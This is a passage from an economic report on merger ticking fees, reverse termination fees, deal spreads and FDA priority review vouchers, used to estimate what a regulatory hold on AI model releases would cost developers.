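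A buyer that expects to pay nothing has little reason to bargain hard over the rate, and these rates don't look carefully estimated. Paramount's stayed at $0.25 when the price rose from $30 to $31, and JetBlue's was an even ten cents.

JetBlue had a different problem, because Spirit had a lower offer from Frontier Airlines and, as the Boston television station WHDH reported, had repeatedly questioned whether regulators would let JetBlue buy it. A higher price would not have addressed that concern, because shareholders would never receive it if the deal was blocked. Cash paid before closing at least partly addressed it, and the $2.50 paid up front mattered more in this respect than the ten cents a month.

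## What does a reverse termination fee pay for?

When a deal fails on antitrust grounds, the reverse fee is what matters to the target, and it is usually large compared with the cost of delay. At the rate of Paramount's ticking fee, a reverse fee of 5% of the price equals the payment for about a year and a half of delay.

### What triggers the fee

The buyer owes nothing while the merger agreement is in force, so one of the companies first has to end it. Antitrust must also be the reason the deal can't close, which in most contracts means one of these events:

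1. A court issues a final order against the deal, after any appeals.
2. An authority that can refuse a merger without going to court, such as the European Commission, prohibits it.
3. The outside date passes and antitrust clearance is still missing.

The buyer normally owes the fee only if regulatory approval is the one condition left unmet. Under its 2022 agreement to buy the design software company Figma, Adobe owed $1 billion if the antitrust conditions were still unmet when the agreement ended, provided that the companies had met or waived all the others. iClarified's *Adobe Abandons $20 Billion Acquisition of Figma* quotes the clause from a company filing. A target whose shareholders haven't yet approved the deal generally can't collect under such a clause.

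Edward Rock, a law professor at New York University, reports in Analysis Group's *The Use of Reverse Termination Fees in Merger Reviews* that about two-thirds of deals that drew a second request had a reverse termination fee. Nearly all of these fees were payable if the end date passed, in most cases only if antitrust approval had not yet been granted.

As in the invented $10 billion deal, the buyer owes the same fee whether regulators ban the deal or only delay it past the last outside date. The buyer owes nothing under this clause for a shorter delay, so dividing the fee by the length of the review does not give a daily price.

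A merger contract could set separate fees for delay and refusal. *Antitrust Breakup Fees*, by Albertson, Cogen and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, describes tiered fees, in which the buyer owes one amount after a final order blocking the deal and another if clearance hasn't come by the end date. Comparing the two amounts would show how differently the parties treat a ban and a missed deadline. But the lawyers found only one tiered fee among the 42 deals with antitrust reverse fees that they counted in 2023.

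Some sellers have negotiated a fee that can be triggered before a court order or a deadline. When the payroll company ADP agreed to buy its rival ProBusiness for $500 million in 2003, it promised a $25 million fee. ProBusiness could end the deal and collect the fee if someone threatened a lawsuit that its board judged reasonably likely to stop the deal or spoil its benefits, according to Afsharipour (2010), in *Transforming the Allocation of Deal Risk Through Reverse Termination Fees*.

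### How large the fees are

A&O Shearman's *Antitrust Reverse Termination Fees* (2019) has the longest series, covering 1,305 negotiated deals between January 2005 and September 2019 in which the buyer was an operating company rather than an investment fund. Only 158, or 12.1%, had an antitrust reverse termination fee. The fees averaged 5.2% of the deal's value, with a median of 4.4%, and ranged from 0.1% to 39.8%. They showed no statistically significant relation to deal size and no trend over time.

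Buyers rarely had to pay. Of the 68 deals with fees that were signed from 2015 onward and had finished antitrust review, 52 won clearance without a challenge and four collapsed, three after a court injunction and one because of agency opposition. At that rate of collapse, a buyer with the median fee would have faced an expected cost of about 0.26% of the deal's value, nearly the same as one month of Paramount's ticking fee.

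Fenwick's figures for 2023 are similar. The fee was between 4% and 7% of deal value in 27 of the 42 deals, above 7% in five and below 4% in ten, with a median of 5%. About 85% of the fees were in deals worth $1 billion or more. Albertson and colleagues report that the percentage tends to be lower in the largest deals, a pattern that does not appear in the longer series.

Two other counts appear to show much higher or much more common fees, but they measure different things. A&O Shearman's *Changing gears* covers private deals the firm worked on. In 2025, a quarter of those that needed antitrust approval had a reverse fee, nearly double the previous year's share, and the average fee was 8% of enterprise value. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey's *2024 Transaction Termination Fee Study* (2025) found reverse fees in 69% of the deals it covered. It counted every kind of reverse fee, including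 those a private equity fund pays if its loans fall through, and left out deals that did not disclose a termination fee.

| Source | Deals in the sample | Deals with a reverse fee | Typical fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&O Shearman, 2005 to September 2019 | 1,305 deals with operating companies as buyers | 158, antitrust only | Mean 5.2%, median 4.4% of transaction value |
| Albertson and colleagues, 2023 | 42 deals, chosen because they had a fee | 42, antitrust only | Median 5% of deal value |
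| Houlihan Lokey, 2024 | 123 purchases of US public companies | 85, all kinds | Median 3.8% of transaction value, 4.0% of enterprise value |
| A&O Shearman, 2025 | The firm's own private deals that needed antitrust approval | About a quarter | Mean 8% of enterprise value |

The percentages in the last column use different measures of a deal's value. *Equity value* is what the buyer pays for the target's shares. *Enterprise value* adds the target's debt and subtracts its cash. If a company's shares cost $10 billion and it has $6 billion of debt and $1 billion of cash, its enterprise value is $15 billion. A $750 million fee is then 7.5% of equity value but 5% of enterprise value. Paramount's $7 billion fee was about 8.6% of what it offered Warner's shareholders, but 6.4% of the $110 billion headline value, which included debt.

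Fees are also reported as a percentage of "transaction value", which databases define in different ways. Houlihan Lokey's version includes the target's cash, which enterprise value subtracts. The private equity firm Silver Lake's $705 million fee in its purchase of the entertainment company Endeavor was 3.2% of transaction value by that definition and 2.3% of enterprise value. For a company with a lot of cash and little debt, the enterprise-value percentage is the higher of the two. So the 8% average for 2025 is not evidence that fees have nearly doubled since 2019, when the median was 4.4%. Equity value is more useful for shareholders deciding whether to accept a bid, because the fee goes to a company whose shares they still own.

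### Competing explanations

The fee seems to compensate the target for the harm its business suffers from waiting for a deal and then losing it. A Tennessee court found such harm in 2007, when it ordered the sportswear retailer Finish Line to complete its purchase of the shoe retailer Genesco. The court found that the pending deal and the lawsuit over it had put Genesco "in a state of limbo," and the merger agreement had stopped it from opening new stores. Rock adds that later buyers may take a failed deal as a sign that something is wrong with the target.

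The reverse termination fee is the same in month 14 as in month 18, even though a longer wait does more damage, so it doesn't vary as compensation would. Many companies also seem to have copied the amount from the fee the target would owe for leaving, usually to accept a better offer. The two fees were equal in most of the 102 agreements with reverse fees that Afsharipour examined from 2003 and 2004. The same was often true in 2008 and 2009, and she suggests that the parties may have skipped any analysis of what a failed deal would cost the target. Matching fees have since become less common. In Houlihan Lokey's 2024 sample, the two fees were equal in only 12% of deals with reverse fees, and the buyer's fee was higher in 81%.

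The law limits the size of the buyer's fee less than the target's. Houlihan Lokey notes that courts worry a target's fee above roughly 3% of the price could deter better bids, a concern the buyer's fee doesn't raise. Courts also traditionally refused to enforce contract penalties, which gave the parties some reason to keep a fee near the likely loss. But *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) reports that Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, now permits penalty clauses in merger agreements, so a fee under the new law need not be close to the target's loss.

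A reverse fee also encourages the buyer to offer remedies, which is the purpose A&O Shearman lists first. Suppose a deal would be worth $1 billion to the buyer after it pays the price, but the agency won't approve the deal unless the buyer sells some factories. Without a fee, the buyer would accept a loss of up to $1 billion on the factories to save the deal. With a $500 million fee, it would accept a loss of up to $1.5 billion, because abandoning the deal would also mean paying the fee.

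But some buyers agree to a fee so that they don't have to promise remedies. Albertson and colleagues describe this as paying to "buy control" of the deal. A&O Shearman's own deals fit that description. As reverse fees became more common in 2025, hell-or-high-water clauses fell to 12% of the deals that needed antitrust approval. However, a few deals in 2023 included both terms.

The fee can also cap the buyer's liability. If a regulator refuses a deal despite the buyer's best efforts, the buyer hasn't broken its promise and would usually owe nothing without a fee clause. The cap matters when the target can argue that the buyer didn't try hard enough. Damages might then include the lost premium, which is the deal price minus what the shares are worth without the deal. Deal Lawyers notes that many buyers have long accepted that they could face such a claim unless the contract made the fee the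 target's only remedy. In the invented deal, if the target is worth $80 a share on its own, the lost premium is $2 billion, or four times the fee.

A cap that applies whatever the buyer does turns the agreement into something like an option. A buyer that can always pay $500 million to leave will complete the $10 billion purchase only if the company is worth more than $9.5 billion to it at closing. When the candy maker Mars agreed to buy Wrigley for $23 billion in 2008, it could leave at any time and for any reason by paying $1 billion. Afsharipour found option-style terms in 8 of 102 agreements with reverse fees from 2003 and 2004, and in 21 of 75 from 2008 and the first half of 2009.

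Quinn (2010), in *Optionality in Merger Agreements*, asks whether buyers want this option because targets already have one. Courts require that a target's board be able to leave for a better offer, so a buyer might negotiate the same right for itself. Quinn tested the idea on 644 acquisitions from 2003 to 2008, including 105 in which an operating company had agreed to a reverse fee. According to Afsharipour, Quinn argues that the two sides' rights to leave for a better offer are not symmetrical.

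The option explanation fits antitrust fees less well than the fees these scholars mostly studied. Failure to win regulatory approval was the least common of the seven triggers Afsharipour tracked in 2008 and 2009. A buyer with an antitrust-only fee can't pay the fee and leave whenever it wants, because its efforts clause requires it to seek approval. It may still be able to let the review drag on until the outside date, especially if the clause is vague.

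### AT&T and T-Mobile

AT&T agreed on March 20, 2011 to buy T-Mobile USA, then the fourth-largest US wireless carrier, from Deutsche Telekom for $39 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the deal on August 31. In November, the companies withdrew their application to the Federal Communications Commission, whose chairman also opposed the deal, according to MPR News' *AT&T agrees to drop bid for T-Mobile* (2011). They ended the agreement on December 19, before any court ruled on the merger.

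Only part of the fee was cash. AT&T paid Deutsche Telekom $3 billion, and Deutsche Telekom's announcement also lists radio spectrum in 128 local markets for T-Mobile and a roaming agreement that let it use AT&T's network for more than seven years. The agreement raised the number of people T-Mobile could reach from 230 million to 280 million. AT&T's *Form 8-K* (2011) put the pre-tax charge for the whole fee at $4 billion, or 10.3% of the deal price, compared with 7.7% for the cash alone.

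The spectrum and roaming look like compensation, since they made T-Mobile a stronger company on its own. The cash is harder to explain as compensation, because T-Mobile had spent nine months waiting on the deal, but its parent received the money and said it would use it to reduce its own debt. The $4 billion is what the package cost AT&T, and the spectrum may have been worth more or less to T-Mobile than it cost AT&T.

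The fee gave AT&T a strong reason to offer remedies, but that was not enough to win approval. Deutsche Telekom said neither authority had shown any sign of dropping its opposition in return for concessions.

AT&T could have agreed to the fee while expecting some risk from regulators, although Fortune (2011) joked that nobody agrees to the largest termination fee of all time with "even an inkling of government opposition." If AT&T had seen a one-in-ten chance of failure, the fee's expected cost would have been $400 million, or about 1% of the price.

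### Adobe and Figma

Adobe announced its $20 billion purchase of Figma on September 15, 2022. Capital Brief's *Adobe and Figma abandon planned $29.8b merger* (the figure is in Australian dollars) reports that regulators in Britain and the European Union objected, and that in November 2023 the UK authority said it would block the deal or require divestitures. The companies gave up on December 18, fifteen months after the announcement. Adobe (2023) said they saw "no clear path" to approval from either authority.

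Neither authority had issued a final ban. The companies ended the merger by mutual agreement, as AT&T and Deutsche Telekom had done, and Adobe paid the $1 billion it had promised, which was 5% of the price. A buyer that expects to owe the fee gains little by waiting until it is formally due, and ending the deal early lets both companies pursue other plans.

It is hard to tell whether the $1 billion fee covered Figma's losses. In July 2024, a funding round valued the company at $12.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That was $7.5 billion less than Adobe had offered, and the fee was less than a seventh of that gap. But the gap includes the premium Adobe was willing to pay and any change in the market for software companies, as well as damage from the wait.

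A year later, in July 2025, Figma sold shares to the public at a price that valued it at $19.3 billion, close to Adobe's offer. Fortune (2025) put its value at roughly $46 billion after trading began the next day. First-day prices can be a poor guide to a company's lasting value, but on that day Figma's shareholders had reason to be glad the merger had failed. Axios' *Figma raises $1.2 billion, creating new playbook for summer IPO* (2025) reports that Figma started planning the share sale almost as soon as the merger collapsed, but was in no hurry because it had Adobe's $1 billion fee.

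### When a target accepts a risky bid

A target may reject the highest bid if the deal is too likely to fail. In the early 1990s, the bankrupt company LTV was selling its aircraft and missile business. Thomson-CSF, a defense electronics company owned mainly by the French government, bid more than the American companies Lockheed and Martin Marietta. LTV still preferred the lower bid, Afsharipour reports, mainly because a foreign buyer needed national-security approval. Thomson then offered to pay $20 million if it didn't get that approval, and the bankruptcy court approved the sale to Thomson.

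The target's choice can be written as an inequality. Let *B* be the bid per share and *p* the probability that the deal closes. If it fails, the shareholders still own a company that would have been worth *S* a share had it never signed. They gain the reverse fee, *F*, and lose *H* to the harm from a failed deal. *A* is the target's best safe alternative, which might be a lower bid with no antitrust problem, a public share offering or staying independent. Ignoring interest, the target should accept if

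*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × (*S* + *F* − *H*) > *A*

Take the invented deal again, with a bid of $100, a fee of $5 and a company worth $80 on its own. Suppose a failed deal would cost the company $12 and the chance of closing is 70%. If the deal fails, the target is left with 80 − 12 + 5, or $73. The bid is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 73, or $91.90, so the target should turn down a bid of $90 that is certain to close but accept one of $95. The fee adds only $1.50 to the bid's value, because the target has a 30% chance of collecting it.

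The buyer could beat the safe $95 by raising its price to about $104.43 or its reverse fee to about $15.33. The target would value the two changes equally. But if the buyer thinks the deal has a 90% chance of closing, the higher price adds $3.99 a share to its expected cost, while the higher fee adds only $1.03. A confident buyer facing a nervous target will therefore prefer to offer a large fee, which may also make the target less nervous. Rock points out that a seller may also accept a lower price in return for better protection.

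The inequality also shows that the size of a fee is weak evidence of the harm a failed deal would cause. Suppose the target's only alternative is to stay independent at $80 a share. At a 70% chance of closing, it should accept the $100 bid with a $5 fee as long as a failed deal would cost it less than about $51.67 a share, because the possible gain from closing can outweigh much uncompensated harm. A $5 fee is therefore consistent with harm of $1, $12 or $50 a share.

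A target should also discount the fee for the chance that the buyer won't pay willingly. Thomson failed to get its approval, ended the agreement and refused to pay, arguing that LTV had not done enough to help. After a seven-day trial, the court awarded LTV $29.3 million for the fee and its expenses.

Google's purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz shows how a buyer can improve a bid by offering both a higher price and more protection if the deal fails. Wiz walked away from a reported $23 billion offer in 2024 and told employees it would seek to go public, according to SiliconANGLE's *In its largest-ever acquisition, Google buys cybersecurity startup Wiz for $32B* (2025). In March 2025, it accepted $32 billion. Sources quoted by Calcalist said the new offer also included a higher reverse fee of more than $3.2 billion, over 10% of the deal's value.

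The higher price probably reflected Wiz's growth rather than a payment for antitrust risk. Semafor's *Google's $32 billion Wiz deal is a natsec gamble* (2025) reports that Wiz's annual recurring revenue rose from $500 million to $700 million between the two bids. That is a 40% increase, and the price rose by 39%, so both offers valued Wiz at about 46 times its recurring revenue.

The larger fee did address the risk. GuruFocus' *Google's $32 Billion Power Play Comes with a Shocking $3.2 Billion Gamble* (2025) attributes the failure of the 2024 talks to antitrust concerns, though an investor website is weak evidence for that. The $3.2 billion fee was more than a quarter of Wiz's roughly $12 billion valuation in its last funding round. If regulators had blocked the deal, Wiz could still have gone public, with much more cash than before.

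Google paid no reverse fee. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere cleared the purchase without conditions, and it closed on March 11, 2026, after a 12-month review, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

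## How much of these terms is the cost of delay, and how much is something else?

A company under review can lose money by waiting, by being refused, and by having to plan without knowing the outcome. Its total expected loss is

*L* = *c* × *m* + *q* × *R* + *U*

Here *c* is the cost of a month's wait, *m* is the expected number of months, *q* is the chance of refusal and *R* is the loss from a refusal. *U* is the cost of not knowing when and how the review will end, measured as the most the company would pay on the day of signing to find out. The company couldn't change the timing or the outcome, but knowing them would let it avoid the financing and staffing problems that an open-ended wait causes.

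For the target's shareholders in the invented $10 billion deal, the risk of refusal costs more than the delay. At 3.5% interest, each month without the $10 billion costs them about $29 million, so a ten-month review costs about $290 million. Under the previous section's assumptions, the deal has a 30% chance of failing, which would leave them with $73 a share instead of $100, even after the reverse fee. A 30% chance of losing $2.7 billion is an expected loss of $810 million. The delay would cost more than the risk of refusal only if the chance of refusal were below about 11%.

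The parts also affect one another, since a longer wait increases the loss on refusal and can itself end the deal.

| Contract term | Part of the loss it affects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking fee | Monthly cost × months | The months before it starts, and deals that fail |
| Outside date | Limits the months, by letting either side end the deal | The cost of each month |
| Reverse fee | Chance of refusal × loss on refusal | Any delay that ends in approval |
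| Efforts clause | Lowers the chance of refusal | The cost of the remedies it requires |

None of these terms pays for uncertainty as such. The purchase price may include something for it, but outsiders can't see how much.

### Three prices for the same month

The invented deal's ticking fee puts the cost of a month's delay at $25 million.

Its reverse fee is $500 million. Spread over a ten-month review, that is $50 million a month, although the fee doesn't depend on the length of the review. The figure is much lower if one allows for the chance that the buyer won't have to pay. At the rate of collapse in A&O Shearman's sample, about 6%, the expected payment is $29 million, or about $3 million a month.

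A third estimate starts from the merger's expected gains. The buyer is paying $10 billion for a company worth $8 billion on its own. If the buyer still expects to come out $1 billion ahead, it must expect the merger to produce $3 billion in gains. Suppose those gains would arrive evenly over three years, until rivals catch up. If rivals will catch up on a fixed date whether or not the deal has closed, each month of delay loses about $83 million of gains.

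| Starting point | Calculation | Cost of a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking fee | $0.25 × 100 million shares | $25 million |
| Reverse fee | $500 million ÷ 10 months | $50 million |
| Forgone gains | $3 billion ÷ 36 months | $83 million |

The estimates differ because they measure losses to different parties. The ticking fee goes to the target's shareholders and the reverse fee to the target company. The forgone gains are the buyer's loss, and no clause covers them because the buyer would have to pay itself. When the two sides' losses are added together, the fees cancel out because one side pays what the other receives, leaving the forgone gains and any damage to the target's business.

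The third estimate depends heavily on whether delay destroys the gains or only postpones them. If the three good years begin whenever the deal closes, the buyer still gets its $3 billion, only later. At a 10% cost of capital, that costs $25 million a month, which matches the ticking fee by coincidence. If the $3 billion would instead all arrive within one year that ends on a fixed date, each month of delay costs $250 million, ten times as much. A short-lived advantage is therefore much more expensive to delay than a lasting one of the same total value.

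### Biases in the contract terms

Companies sign only the deals that seem worth the wait. Suppose many possible mergers would each bring $3 billion in gains, and waiting would cost between $50 million and $500 million a month, depending on the merger. If reviews take ten months, companies that expect to lose more than $300 million a month won't sign. Even a perfect study of signed contracts would then find no cost above $300 million a month, so it would understate what companies in general would lose from a compulsory wait. A hold would be compulsory for an AI developer that has already trained its model, whereas companies can avoid a merger review by not signing a deal.

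Selection can also work in the other direction, making the average reverse fee overstate the risk in an ordinary merger. Only about one in eight of the deals in A&O Shearman's long series had an antitrust reverse fee, presumably the ones in which the parties saw some danger.

Bargaining power can make the terms better or worse for the target. It helped Change Healthcare get an unusually high price for extra time, while a target with no other bidder might get no ticking fee, even if it stood to lose a lot by waiting.

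Capped fees don't show how large the biggest losses are, because the cap could be $500 million whether failure would cost the target $600 million or $2 billion. Most fees also never come due, so the amounts may be rough guesses, like the round-number ticking fees in the Paramount and JetBlue deals.

Customers don't sign merger agreements, so the terms leave out their losses. Suppose a merger would let two companies raise prices, adding $25 million a month to their profits and costing their customers $30 million a month. A ten-month review would cost the companies $250 million but save the customers $300 million. If the merger would lower prices instead, the review would cost customers money too. A bad merger that wins approval can cost customers money for years, but the buyer owes no reverse fee for it and, if approval is quick, no ticking fee either.

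### The deal spread

Stock prices provide a measure that the merging companies don't negotiate. After a company announces that it will be bought for cash, its shares usually trade somewhat below the offer price, and this gap is called the *deal spread*. Investors known as merger arbitrageurs buy the shares, earning the spread if the deal closes and usually losing much more if it fails.

Let *B* be the offer, *P* the market price and *D* what a share would be worth after a failure. The deal closes with probability *p* after *t* years, and investors require a yearly return of *r*. If they are willing to pay exactly the expected value, discounted for the wait, then

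*B* − *P* = (1 − *p*) × (*B* − *D*) + *r* × *t* × *P*

The first part of the right-hand side is the expected loss from failure, and the second is the return investors need for tying up their money.

In the invented deal, *B* is $100 and *D* is $73. Suppose investors see a 90% chance of closing, expect to wait a year and require a 3.5% return. The shares should then trade at about $94.01, for a spread of $5.99. The risk of failure accounts for $2.70 of the spread and time for $3.29. If the chance of closing fell to 70%, the spread would widen to $11.21 because of the added risk.

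An outsider sees only the $5.99 spread. It would be the same if investors were certain the deal would close but expected it to take 22 months. To separate the effect of delay from the risk of failure, the outsider has to estimate what the shares would be worth after a failure, which nobody observes unless the deal fails.

News about timing can help isolate the cost of delay. If a court postponed its decision by six months without changing the odds of the deal closing, the shares in the example should fall by about $1.56. But such news usually changes the odds too. A second request, for example, means both a longer wait and a higher risk of a challenge.

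Even an estimate that isolated the time part would not measure how delay affects a business. The $1.56 comes to $26 million a month for the whole company, all of it interest. The formula leaves out the gains the buyer forgoes by waiting, because the target's shareholders receive $100 whether or not the buyer has lost anything.

The spread is better evidence about the risk of failure. In *Characteristics of Risk and Return in Risk Arbitrage*, Mitchell and Pulvino (2001) studied 4,750 mergers announced between 1963 and 1998. They measured the spread as a percentage of the target's market price, which would make it 6.4% in the example. In deals that succeeded, the median spread narrowed steadily to zero as closing approached. In deals that failed, it stayed wide until the day the companies announced the termination, when it jumped from 15% to more than 30%. Investors had evidently seen a higher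 risk of failure in these deals, but were far from certain they would fail.

Mitchell and Pulvino also found that arbitrageurs earned more than the strategy's risk seemed to justify. They simulated a fund that bought into deals without trying to guess which would succeed. Its excess return was about 4% a year after trading costs. The fund did badly when the market fell sharply, perhaps because buyers are more likely to abandon an agreed price after a crash. In months when stocks fell by at least 4%, the fund's returns moved about half as much as the market's, but in other months they hardly followed it.

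Part of the spread therefore pays investors for trading costs and the risk of a crash, which are unrelated to regulators. Small changes in this part can greatly change the chance of closing that the formula gives. If investors in the invented deal required a 5.5% return instead of 3.5%, a price of $94.01 would imply a 97% chance of closing instead of 90%. If they required the full four extra percentage points, the implied chance would exceed 100%, so at least one of the other assumptions would have to be wrong.

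The deals in the study also took an average of only 59.3 trading days, or less than three months, from the bid to the end, so interest would have been a smaller part of the spread than in a deal that faces a year of review. Spreads have changed since those deals. *Merger Arbitrage Investment*, a paper on the strategy for small investors, reports that Jetley and Ji (2010) found that spreads fell significantly after 2002 but remained positive. Someone comparing spreads across decades could easily mistake a change in the arbitrage market for a change in the cost of review.

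### What drug companies pay for four months

Drug companies in the United States can buy a faster regulatory review more directly. In 2007, Congress created the *priority review voucher* to encourage work on neglected diseases, and it later added rare pediatric diseases and treatments for public health emergencies. A company that wins approval for an eligible drug gets a voucher from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it can use for a faster review of a different drug or sell to another company. In *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, Ridley (2017), a Duke University economist who helped design the program, puts the time saved at about four months.

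A priority review voucher buys an earlier FDA decision without guaranteeing approval, so its price reflects the cost of delay with much less of the refusal risk that affects merger terms. The user also pays the FDA a comparatively small fee, about $1.96 million in fiscal 2026 according to figures in Lachman Consultants' *Fee Rate Announced for Using a Priority Review Voucher* (2025).

Priority review vouchers sold for $180 million to $205 million in deals announced in 2026. Rocket Pharmaceuticals received the lowest price in April (Fierce Pharma, *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*), and Denali sold a voucher for $195 million in June (RTTNews, *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*). Egetis Therapeutics received a voucher on September 28 and agreed to sell it for $190 million, but the sale had to wait for the Hart-Scott-Rodino period to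 expire. Fortress Biotech and its subsidiary Cyprium agreed to sell a voucher for $205 million in February (Salgaller, 2026, *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*), and BioNTech paid the same price for one in November.

Divided by four, these prices come to between $45 million and $51 million for each month saved. BioNTech paid cash for a voucher to use on an unnamed late-stage cancer drug, even though it had lost €1.17 billion in the first nine months of the year and was closing factories, according to trend.at's *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV* (2026).

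The pediatric part of the program, which produced these vouchers, lapsed at the end of 2024. Congress renewed it on February 3, 2026, through September 30, 2029, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget* (2026). The FDA quietly shelved a separate program with a similar name, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, Liu (2026) reported in November in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. Experts had questioned how the agency chose the recipients, according to Barrie (2026) in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*.

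### Why $50 million a month is not a general price

Companies use vouchers on the drugs for which time is worth most. Ridley, Martín Lasanta and colleagues (2024), in *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, estimated how much the same saving would be worth for different drugs. They took ten products whose makers had used US vouchers and asked what a European review two quarters shorter would have added to their value. In simplified form, a drug's value is

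*V* = the sum over all quarters of (1 + *k*) × *N* ÷ (1 + *i*)^(*t* + *d*)

*N* is net sales in the *t*-th quarter after launch, *d* is the number of quarters before launch, and *i* is the cost of capital, which the paper sets at 2.5% a quarter. The term *k* is a bonus for reaching the market ahead of competitors. The value of a voucher is *V* with the shorter wait minus *V* with the longer one.

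Launching six months earlier was estimated to be worth a median of €98 million, or about €16 million a month. The estimates ranged from €13 million for a diabetes drug to €411 million for an HIV drug. These figures assume that generic copies arrive on a fixed date, so an earlier launch adds six months of sales. If generics also arrive six months earlier, the drug makes the same sales sooner, and the median falls to €79 million. The drop is modest because the model gives each drug 13 years of sales, and an extra six months at the end is worth little today.

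Ridley and colleagues found that faster work by the regulator explained only part of the time saved. Accelerated reviews in Europe were 182 days shorter on average, but only 66 days shorter excluding the pauses in which companies gather more information. Companies can lengthen a merger review in the same way by producing documents slowly.

Scarcity also affects the price. A study by Ridley and Stephane Régnier estimated that a voucher would be worth $234 million if it were the only one for sale, but $39 million to $79 million if there were four, according to BioCentury's *Study warns against flooding Priority Review voucher market* (2016). Per month saved, the price falls from about $58 million to between $10 million and $20 million, even though each voucher saves the same amount of time. When more vouchers are available, some go to drugs for which speed is worth less, and the price falls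 toward what speed is worth for those drugs.

Voucher prices have sometimes moved in the expected direction. AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher in 2015, but by 2017 vouchers were selling for $125 million to $150 million as more came to market, according to RAPS's *As Transparency on Priority Review Vouchers Fades*. The effect of the recent lapse is less clear, partly because so few vouchers are sold that one eager buyer can move the price. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold a voucher for $200 million in 2025, the highest price in almost a decade, and BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* (2026) notes that Congress had still not renewed the program when Jazz announced the sale. But other vouchers sold that year for $150 million and $155 million, and prices stayed high after the renewal.

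*The Commercial Market For Priority Review Vouchers* (Ridley and Régnier, 2016) estimated that a third of a voucher's commercial value comes from taking market share from competitors. That third would largely disappear if the FDA sped up every drug equally. At a price of $190 million, removing it would lower the value of a month from about $48 million to $32 million. A delayed company also loses fewer customers to its rivals if they have to wait equally long. An AI developer can therefore lose more customers under a *single-firm hold*, which stops one developer while its rivals keep selling, than under a *common hold*, which applies to all of them on equal terms.

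A faster review can also harm others. Ridley points out that the FDA can't easily hire reviewers each time someone uses a voucher, even with the extra fee, so the work may fall on staff who have other drugs to assess. Reviewers with less time could also be less careful, although Ridley and colleagues report no evidence that this has happened in the US program. The price of a voucher doesn't reflect these possible harms or the benefit to patients who get the second drug four months sooner.

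### Which measure suits which question

| What one wants to know | Best available measure | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| What late payment costs the target's shareholders | Ticking fee | Allow for the months before the fee starts |
| How likely investors think approval is | Deal spread | Test several values for a failed deal and for the required return |
| How much a buyer will stake on approval | Reverse fee | Multiply by the chance of having to pay |
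| What a month is worth to the seller of a finished product | Voucher price | Adjust for scarcity, competition and the choice of drug |
| What delay costs the combined business | Forecast of forgone gains | Separate lost gains from postponed ones |

A release hold is closest to the fourth row, because the developer has a finished product and wants an earlier answer. The voucher's dollar price can't be applied to AI releases, since even among drugs the value of the same amount of time varies thirtyfold. But the cost of a hold can be estimated with the same method, by comparing sales with and without the wait and separately counting the sales that rivals would take. This requires a sales forecast, which for a new AI model would usually have to come from the developer. Unlike a voucher buyer, the developer would not be backing that forecast with its own money.

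## Do deadlines and fees change how firms deal with the regulator?

Public companies file their merger agreements, so a regulator can look up how much the buyer will owe if the deal fails and when the contract runs out. The buyer knows the regulator can see these terms when it writes its offer and when it decides whether to settle or go to court. Fees and deadlines can therefore change the review, including how long it takes.

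### Reverse fees as a signal and as a reason to fight

Choi and Wickelgren (2019), in *Reverse Breakup Fees and Antitrust Approval*, model a merger review as a game between a buyer, a target and a regulator. The two law professors set out the moves in this order:

1. The buyer learns whether its deal would help or harm competition. The regulator doesn't know.
2. The buyer makes the target a take-it-or-leave-it offer, consisting of a price and a reverse fee.
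3. The regulator reads the contract and gets some free but imperfect evidence about the deal. The evidence looks bad more often for harmful deals than for good ones.
4. The regulator either lets the deal through or sues. If it sues, both sides spend money on the case and a court decides.

The model assumes that the regulator always loses when it sues over a good deal. When it sues over a harmful deal, the regulator's chance of winning falls as the buyer spends more on its defense.

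The fee can work as a signal because a buyer with a good deal doesn't expect to pay it. In the invented $10 billion deal, the buyer expects to gain $1 billion. Suppose the evidence looks bad for 80% of harmful deals and 20% of good ones, the regulator sues whenever it looks bad, and courts block 60% of the harmful deals they hear. For simplicity, assume the price is fixed and there are no legal bills.

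The buyer in a harmful deal has a 48% chance of losing the deal (0.8 × 0.6) if it offers the same fee as everyone else. If it offers no fee while the good buyers do, the regulator can tell that the deal is harmful and will certainly sue, which raises the chance of losing to 60%.

| Reverse fee | Good deal: expected gain with the fee | Harmful deal: expected gain with the fee | Harmful deal: expected gain without it |
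|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $472 million | $400 million |
| $250 million | $1 billion | $400 million | $400 million |
| $500 million | $1 billion | $280 million | $400 million |

Below $250 million, every buyer offers the fee, so the regulator learns nothing from it. Above that, buyers with harmful deals would be better off not offering it.

But buyers with harmful deals wouldn't all leave the fee out. If only good deals carried it, the regulator would stop suing over deals with a fee, and buyers with harmful deals could safely offer one again. So in the model, only some of these buyers offer the fee, and the regulator sues over only some of the suspicious deals that carry it. In the example, it would sue over 83% of those deals if the fee were $500 million and 63% if it were $1 billion.

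The second effect of the fee is that it makes losing in court more expensive. Let *G* be the buyer's gain from the deal, *F* the fee and π(*s*) the chance that a court blocks the deal when the buyer spends *s* on the case. The buyer chooses *s* to maximize

(1 − π(*s*)) × *G* − π(*s*) × *F* − *s*

An extra dollar on lawyers is worth spending if it cuts the buyer's chance of losing by more than 1 ÷ (*G* + *F*), where *G* is the buyer's gain from the deal and *F* is the break fee. Suppose *G* is $1 billion and another $60 million on lawyers would cut that chance by five percentage points. Without a fee, the cut is worth $50 million to the buyer, so it doesn't spend the money. With a $500 million fee, the cut is worth $75 million, so it spends the $60 million.

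The regulator then wins less often against harmful deals. If the fee is large enough, suing may no longer be worth the cost to the regulator, even when the evidence suggests the deal is harmful, and both kinds of buyer will offer a fee that large. Choi and Wickelgren rank this as the worst outcome.

### When banning the fee is best

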